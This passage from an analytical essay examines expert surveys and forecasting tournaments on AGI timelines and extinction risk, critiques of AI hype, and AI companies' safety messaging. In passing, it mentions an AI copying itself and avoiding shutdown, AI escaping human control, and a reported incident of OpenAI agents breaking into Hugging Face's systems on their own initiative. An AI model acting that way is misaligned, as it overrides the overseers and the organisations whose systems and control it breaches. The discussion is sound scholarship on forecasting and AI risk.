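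In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Its members felt that the warnings, which had come from outside AI, were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. He credited deep learning, with far more data and computing power than before. The field had not predicted this advance, he added, and many researchers had given up on neural networks.

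Selman's account is useful because he had no reason to flatter the outsiders. It suggests that the scientists were comfortable because progress was slow, and that they were poor judges of how long it would stay slow. But the outsiders, including Yudkowsky, had not foreseen the advance either.

### Twenty years of polls

A vote at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College gives a better idea of what AI researchers thought when the dispute began. The conference marked the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave the field its name. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The organisers had asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% answered that it would take more than 50 years and another 41% answered "never". Only 7%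 chose a date within 25 years, as Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 required. Asking about "every other aspect" set a high standard, but the critics were right that his timetable was a minority view among specialists.

Three years later, a survey at a different conference produced very different results. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed people at AGI-09, a meeting for researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-level ability. Müller and Bostrom report that 21 people answered, on paper and not anonymously. Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Baum and colleagues found that the experts strongly disagreed about the dates and even about the order of the milestones. One of the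 three surveyors, the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel, had made very bold claims himself.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms at another conference on machine intelligence in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom tried to reach beyond the enthusiasts by surveying four groups: a philosophy of AI conference, two meetings on AGI, the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They asked the 549 people they invited when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. Together, the 170 people who replied gave a 10% chance of this by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

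Response rates varied widely. They were 65% among people at the AGI meetings, 29% among the most cited authors and 10% among the Greek researchers, so people from the AGI meetings supplied 42% of the answers. The groups differed only moderately about dates, with a median of 2050 among the most cited authors, but they differed more about what would follow. The AGI group gave a median 90% chance that superintelligence would arrive within 30 years of such a machine, while the most cited authors gave 50%. Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts saw a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity, though the figure among the most cited authors was 21%.

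The largest series of surveys began in 2016, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts led a survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences. She repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a more demanding standard than Müller and Bostrom had used.

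| Survey | Asked in | Answers | Response rate | What machines must do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | 21 | unknown | Pass the Turing test | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | 35 | 41% | Reach human level | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | 21% | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
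| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 | 17% | Same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same | 2047 |

Grace and colleagues calculated the dates in the last three rows by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not simple medians. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

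The date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers were evidently responding to events, as Selman's colleagues had. But they had not become steadily more optimistic, since respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that were also in the 2016 survey.

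Grace and colleagues also asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, describing a scenario in which AI does nearly all research and, within five years, technology advances more than ten times as fast. The median answer was "even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which is far from both the panel's "overall skepticism" and confidence. When they asked in the same survey for the chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of human-level machines, the median was 10%. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

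More recent studies have asked about speed and danger. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews in 2025 with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who may have seen more of the evidence or may believe more in their product. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what pace would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. Opinion has probably moved since then,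 although the two surveys asked different questions.

### How wording moves the dates

The 2023 survey asked its timing questions in two forms, split evenly. Some respondents were given a probability, such as 50%, and named the year by which AI would have that chance of reaching a given milestone. Others were given a year, such as 20 years ahead, and estimated the probability. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both, but respondents who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who estimated probabilities put it 34 years away.

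Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks.

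Grace and colleagues do not know why the question about tasks produced a date of 2047 and the question about occupations produced 2116. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without serious disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people how much those jobs involve. Believers can correctly cite the survey for the earlier date, and sceptics for the later one.

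Probabilities of disaster can be even more sensitive. In a 2022 experiment, college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the form of the question. The low answers came from people who had first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X". Grace, in *FAQ*, doubts that AI researchers are so easily moved. The median researcher in 2023 put the risk of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% in three of the four questions about it, and at 10% in the other. Someone who meant one in a million would more naturally have typed 0% or 1%. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show that 5% is accurate.

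### Who declines to answer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. If many sceptics also refused to answer, the surveys would make the field look more convinced than it was. Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email to answer. Three did. Two of them were in the group of most cited authors, and both expected human-level machines earlier than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three answers were too few to settle the matter.

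A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, raised the same objection, suspecting that researchers who were not worried about AI had never opened the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers also complained about the framing of the questions and about funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI.

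Grace replied that the invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and that respondents could earn $50. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The most convincing check is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so were unlikely to have taken part out of worry, also gave a median estimate of 5%. Only twelve people explained in 2024 why they had declined. Two of them cited harms they expected from such research, including drawing attention away from present problems.

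These checks make a large bias unlikely, but they cannot rule one out, because 85% of the people invited did not take part. In 2023, 58% of respondents, or about 9% of everyone invited, gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Strictly, the survey proves only that this 9% holds the view, but that is more than 1,500 published researchers, enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. Critics could have made that claim more safely in the 2000s, when polls were too small to test it.

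Self-selected respondents can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put nearly the same question to people attending a public event about AI existential risk at Harvard University. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the figure for AI researchers.

### Forecasters against specialists

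Surveys give people little reason to think hard about their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried to give them more reason in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the risks of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were specialists, and the rest were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mainly about world politics. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, explains that participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion and were rewarded both for accuracy and for persuading others.

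This was a good setting for argument to bring the two sides together, but they still disagreed. According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. General existential-risk specialists gave 4.75%. The AI experts were a small group, and the margin of error around their median ran from about 0.5% to 10%.

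The Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive design called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 22 participants included a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

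The participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to a top crux would be expected to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. A good part of the disagreement was about how soon such things could happen, as the groups were much closer on a longer and broader question. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%.

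Fisher and Severini (2025) offer an explanation for this stubbornness in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society disagree mainly about how technology and history work, and that technical knowledge of present systems cannot settle that disagreement. They cite the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed". If they are right, AI researchers who answer polls are well informed, but the subject lies partly outside their training. The same argument applies to philosophers and historians, who know less about AI systems.

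### Who was closer

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that both groups underestimated AI progress on three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

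The superforecasters were further off than the specialists on the best-known question, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They gave it a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both forecasts were poor, with Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

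The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, started in 2025. It surveys 339 experts in computing, industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about once a month to track how their opinions change. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the typical expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

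In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that when over 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed in December 2024, their median date for an advance of this kind was about 2054. Their median was about 28 years too late, on a question within their own field.

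Todd, a member of the panel, compared several of its forecasts with results. He had predicted a score of 23% on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, higher than the average expert, superforecaster or member of the public. The best model scored 53% a year before that deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion by July. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public were the slowest and that AI experts were somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen.

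Todd chose these examples himself and had taken a side in the argument he was assessing, so they are not a fair sample of the panel's predictions. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. The sceptics' caution has proved more accurate about AI's economic effects than about its capabilities.

The panel's opinions changed more visibly in response to events than the tournament's had in response to debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question after nine months about how much AI would matter by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards rate 7 and electricity rates 8. Experts' ratings rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasts of METR's time horizon show why people kept having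 to revise their views. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and experts expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do. The survey defined it as an affordable system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. If that happens, the median dates were 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen. For someone who holds the experts' median views, the overall chance by 2050 is therefore 80% of 50%, or 40%, and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

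### From benchmarks to extinction

These results are good evidence about bias in dates. If a group repeatedly expects AI progress to be slower than it is, it makes sense to move its other AI dates earlier. It is unclear how much earlier, because the misses have a common cause. Progress in general was faster than people expected, so ten missed benchmarks may be little more evidence of bias than one. Forecasters can also be accurate over a year without agreeing about the longer run. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who answered a 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, twenty years before the expert panel's.

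The results are much weaker evidence about extinction. A reader in 2022 who gave equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would have put the risk at about 1.7%. The experts had given the Olympiad medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. Raising the experts' weight in that proportion gives them 79% of the total and moves the estimate to about 2.4%. Even this modest change assumes that people who are better at forecasting AI progress are also better at judging its danger. Someone could forecast benchmarks accurately and still be wrong about whether a superintelligence would have harmful goals or whether people could correct it.

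Near-term results could still help explain why the two groups disagree. If the superforecasters gave a low estimate of extinction risk mainly because they expected slow progress, that estimate should have risen now that they expect AGI by about 2047. Asking the 2022 participants the same question again would show whether it has. If it has not, they must have other reasons for thinking the danger is small, and those reasons would be more informative than the estimate itself.

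## Money, institutions and audiences

Forecasts of superintelligence lead donors to give money, researchers to change careers and politicians to hold hearings long before anyone can check whether the forecasts are accurate. Calling the forecasts hype is partly a claim about these effects. Budgets, share sales and experiments with readers can provide evidence for or against that claim, even if nobody knows whether or when superintelligence will arrive.

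### How promises and warnings recruit

Sociologists have studied such effects for more than twenty years under the name "sociology of expectations". Their basic idea is that a promise about a technology helps bring together the people and money needed to build it. Engineers say that a device is possible, and a funder pays for a first attempt. Other researchers then describe their own work as a contribution to the effort because grants are available for it, and rivals join because they fear missing out. By then the promise has become a goal, and people who doubt it have to explain why they are not taking part. According to a page on AI hype from 4S, a scholarly society for the study of science and technology, the excitement can also cloud judgement and conceal who holds power.

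Vague promises often attract the most support. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on earlier studies of expectations to explain why. A technology with no fixed use can attract investors, scientists and officials who each expect something different from it, and its promoters can change the promise after a disappointment. A drug like insulin, by contrast, has one use, so everybody can see whether it fails. Artificial general intelligence is an extreme case of a general promise, since the promise is a machine that can do anything.

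Warnings can attract support in the same way. If a machine might kill everyone, governments need advice from the people who understand it, and a rival's progress becomes a reason to hurry. The Singularity Institute's history contains an example. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping the AI company DeepMind get funding, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent most of those years warning that such a machine would probably be deadly. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped fund the work he was warning against, an effect nobody could have discovered by asking about his motives.

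This theory fits too many cases to separate hype from an ordinary large project. Expectations also attracted money and allies to vaccines, the Moon landing and the campaign against global warming. To establish that claims about AI were hype, a critic has to show that they were stronger than the evidence.

### Criti-hype, TESCREAL and deep hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that both depends on and feeds the hype it attacks. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to software that supposedly detects emotions. A US senator had worried that governments could use it to identify dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. A law based on that fear might ban the software at protests but still let employers use it on job applicants. It would also lend weight to the makers' claim that the software works, which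 the science of emotion gives good reason to doubt. The paper borrows a distinction between "wishful worries" about a mythical version of a technology and the "actual agonies" that the real one causes.

Vinsel's original essay relied on chosen examples, so it identifies a habit but doesn't measure how common it is. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he also criticised his own field in 2024, complaining that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest fashionable invention, which few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now.

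A larger limit is that a worry counts as criti-hype only if the technology cannot do what people fear. Emotion detection is a good example because the evidence against it is strong. When Vice interviewed Vinsel for a podcast about AI doom, the presenter joked that people who say such technologies could ruin us all are selling something, but their claims could still be true. In 2021, a warning that AI agents would break into another company's computers on their own initiative would have looked like a wishful worry. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face.

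Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the present harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres asked in 2024 why so many people wanted to build AGI at all. They traced the goal to a set of overlapping movements they called TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do today. They concluded that the values behind the goal go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

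Critics who use the label "TESCREAL" trace people, ideas and donors from one movement to the next. This reveals something about institutions, because the same few names recur, but it is weaker as an explanation of what people do now. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative. The question is reasonable because the bundle includes both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to stop anyone from building it. Their shared ancestry cannot explain why they disagree. An idea's history also doesn't show that it is false, and neither does its resemblance to religion.

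*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records the related charge that rich and powerful people worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone. The charge would be easy to test by asking people of different incomes what they fear. As a criticism of the Institute's argument, it has the same weakness as the genealogy, because the danger would still reach the rich even if it reached them last.

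Belsunces Gonçalves tried to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted so long. Ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints. He coined the term "deep hype" for promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time. Almost nobody can check such promises now, and money keeps coming in. He read statements by AI leaders and sorted the uncertainties they rely on into nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

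He cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved when it had earned at least $100 billion in profit, a test of commercial success rather than intelligence. He also points to Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers an identity system for a world full of AI. Altman was therefore selling both AI and a remedy for a problem it causes.

The paper is openly theoretical, and Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements. He suggests that leaders change their predicted dates to suit funding rounds and competition, but he does not compare the timing of the statements with that of the rounds, which would be quite easy. He places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after Altman's Senate testimony, but the letter came almost two months before it. Some of the predictions he quotes are easier to check than one would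 expect from his theory. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, expected it to begin in 2030.

His theory is also hard to disprove. When technology leaders ask for regulation, he sees them shaping the rules to suit themselves, and when they oppose it, he sees hostility to democracy. He calls AGI a fiction because it is not technically feasible, which assumes an answer to the question of whether claims about AGI are true. He also lists brain-computer interfaces among the technologies that always stay just out of reach, although one had turned a woman's attempted speech into text two years earlier.

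Other writers in this tradition also slip from discussing the effects of ideas to judging their truth. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) describes how the study of existential risk won funding from the technology industry, which is a fair point about institutions. He then argues against Bostrom that a program has no reason to make domination its ultimate goal. But Bostrom's paperclip machine seeks power only as a means of making paperclips, so it needs no such goal.

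### What the Singularity Institute had to sell

These theories were made for an industry with enormous sums at stake, and they fit the Institute of the 2000s badly. It was a charity with a handful of paid staff. Its cofounder Brian Atkins had paid for much of the early work, and the investor Peter Thiel later became its largest donor. In 2009 its budget was about $540,000. Anthropic raised about 150,000 times as much, more than $81 billion, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

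The Institute sold tickets to the Singularity Summit and asked for donations, but it had no product whose price would rise if people believed in superintelligence. Its reliance on donations still gave it a motive to exaggerate, because people who think the world is in danger give more, and salaries and reputations depended on those gifts. But in 2012 its staff also told supporters to distrust every predicted date for AI, including early ones, which one would not expect from people who only wanted donations.

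Kurzweil had far more to sell. He wrote popular books, gave lectures and cofounded a business that sold supplements to people who hoped to live long enough to benefit from future medicine. If the charge of hype depends on commercial interest, it applies better to his promises than to the Institute's warnings. The critics had interests too. Lanier sold books, for example, but their sales didn't depend on readers believing in a date for AI.

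### Karnofsky's review

The Institute's most useful critic in this period was Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was deciding whether to recommend it. In May 2012 he published a long review on LessWrong and concluded that he would not advise people to donate. He accepted that the danger from AI might be real and, unlike many earlier critics, judged the cause separately from the organisation.

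Three of his objections concerned the Institute's ideas. He thought a superintelligence built to pursue even a carefully designed "friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous, because the designers might have made a mistake. He argued that the Institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts, and a tool, which calculates an answer and shows it to a person. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it finds a route but does not drive the car. He also thought the Institute's scenario required more separate things to go wrong than its staff admitted, so it was much less likely than it sounded.

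His other objections concerned the organisation. It had few endorsements from people with impressive achievements in relevant fields, and it had not tested its abilities on problems where outsiders could judge the results. Its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational, though they had few accomplishments to support this. He also noted that it had lost nearly $120,000 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world made a donation worthwhile, since supporting a weak organisation might not help its cause.

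Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism of how it had been run and pointed to recent improvements in planning and reporting. Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools by saying that a program that searches through possible plans and prints the best one needs some measure of "best", so the problem of specifying good goals remains. People might also carry out a plan they couldn't check. Karnofsky's proposal has since been weakened further because companies have turned many of their systems into agents for customers who want work done, not just advice about how to do it.

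Karnofsky later changed his mind about how important the danger was. Open Philanthropy, the funding organisation he went on to lead, gave the renamed Institute $500,000 in 2016 while expressing strong reservations about its research. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. A reader who judges people by their interests should therefore give his 2012 review more weight than his later opinions, although he may have had good reasons for changing them.

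### Why AI companies talk about danger

Company leaders were talking about AI risk before they had much to sell. Early in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Former OpenAI staff, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a company devoted to safety. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists both Amodeis and two other Anthropic cofounders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, among the signers.

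Talk of danger can benefit a company by helping it hire people who worry about AI, giving lawmakers a reason to ask for its advice, and signalling to investors that its product will be very powerful. The same description can serve equally well as a warning or a sales pitch. For example, the Future of Life Institute notes that Dario Amodei likens the AI he expects, possibly in 2026 or 2027, to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

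According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), MIT Technology Review called the company's public messages a master class in "narrative capture". The magazine reported that Jack Clark, a cofounder, had told bankers and lawmakers at an International Monetary Fund meeting that the Singularity had already begun, and that Olah had told the Pope about evidence of internal states in the company's models that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that using human words for what machines do leads audiences to infer abilities the machines lack. Olah's word "functionally" guards against that inference, but many listeners will have missed it.

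About 100 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, deal with risks. The length alone shows little, because US law requires companies to disclose their main risks and lawyers want a long list in case investors sue over an omission. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company told investors its views on safety could bring political backlash and "disproportionate regulatory action".

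Warnings also give critics a standard to hold companies to. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI and had gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the findings and an objection from Mistral, the French company that scored last. Mistral said that the index penalised companies that let customers download and adapt their models, and that letting a handful of firms decide behind closed doors what was safe for everyone was itself dangerous. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on these dangers, so it has a stake in the grades it gives, but the changes in military policy are a matter of record.

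### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They said it used "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and that it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that would serve its own interests. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

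The Center for AI Safety led the effort. It was also behind the extinction statement that Anthropic's founders had signed in 2023. In the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signers within a week. The signers included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Hofstadter signed too, as did Torres, who was listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", and Pinker, who had said in 2008 that the Singularity would never come. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, had also signed.

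The people who have warned longest about AI danger were attacking Anthropic, the company that had profited most visibly from sounding like them, when the attack could do it the most damage. This is hard to reconcile with the view that all talk of AI danger is marketing for the industry. Soares, at least, complained that Anthropic acted as if the danger were smaller than it said, and none of these longtime critics were accusing the company of inventing the danger. Signers such as Pinker and Verdon may have joined for different reasons.

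Vinsel's idea is still somewhat persuasive here, because anyone who tells investors that a company may build a machine beyond human control is also telling them that its technology is extraordinary. The sale went ahead at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and was the largest in history, so the statement did not visibly frighten buyers away. But nobody knows what Anthropic would have raised without it, and one share sale is not enough evidence to tell whether such attacks help or hurt their target.

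### Do warnings crowd out other worries?

Nordmann argued in 2007 that imagined futures draw concern away from present problems that need it. After ChatGPT's release, many people made the same charge against warnings about extinction, most of them without measurements to support it. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. A House of Lords committee said such fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

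Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about either AI catastrophes, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

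Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
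|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for present harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability for present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
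| Likelihood of present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. Six of the seven changes in ratings of present harms were increases, though most were too small to distinguish from chance. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had also distracted people from present harms. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

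The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and if all the effects were really zero, about three would look significant at the usual 5% level by luck. They adjusted the figures to account for this, which left the result just short of significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in that experiment implies that the true change was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, a range that includes a small drop but not one of 0.42. However, people in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, while people in the third rated them all.

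Reading a few alarming headlines does not seem to make people care less about present harms, at least straight away. Years of coverage might have a different effect. The control group had already lived through more than a year of public argument about extinction, so the experiments measured only the effect of a little more exposure to it.

They also measured concern, which does not necessarily rise or fall with funding. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a newspaper has one front page, a parliament has limited hours, and a funder cannot spend the same money on both superintelligence research and studies of biased hiring software. Nordmann's complaint was largely about this kind of scarcity. Testing it would mean counting grants, hearings, laws and articles before and after the warnings of 2023, and estimating what would have happened without those warnings. The totals might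 rise for both subjects, since fear of extinction could bring in donors who would never have paid for research on hiring software.

### Benefit, sincerity and truth

AI companies have fairly clearly gained the most from the discourse, but the organisations that oppose them have gained too. DAIR links to a report that one cryptocurrency investor gave the Future of Life Institute more than half a billion dollars, about a thousand times the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget. Critics who give Anthropic's warnings less weight because of its income should also give the campaigners' claims somewhat less weight.

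Sincerity is harder to judge, but people sometimes show it by acting against their own interests. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction. Fortune (2026) reported his view that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. But he did not think his former colleagues were pretending. In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he said that people there understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to win the race themselves. His account is good evidence that they were sincere, because he had no wish to defend the company, although the belief he described also suits the company very well.

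Dario Amodei and Kaplan joined more than 1,000 AI workers in supporting an international effort to find ways to slow the most advanced AI. Their support is weaker evidence than a resignation, since a slowdown that bound every company would not put Anthropic behind its rivals. Still, one would not expect it from people who thought the danger was only a sales pitch.

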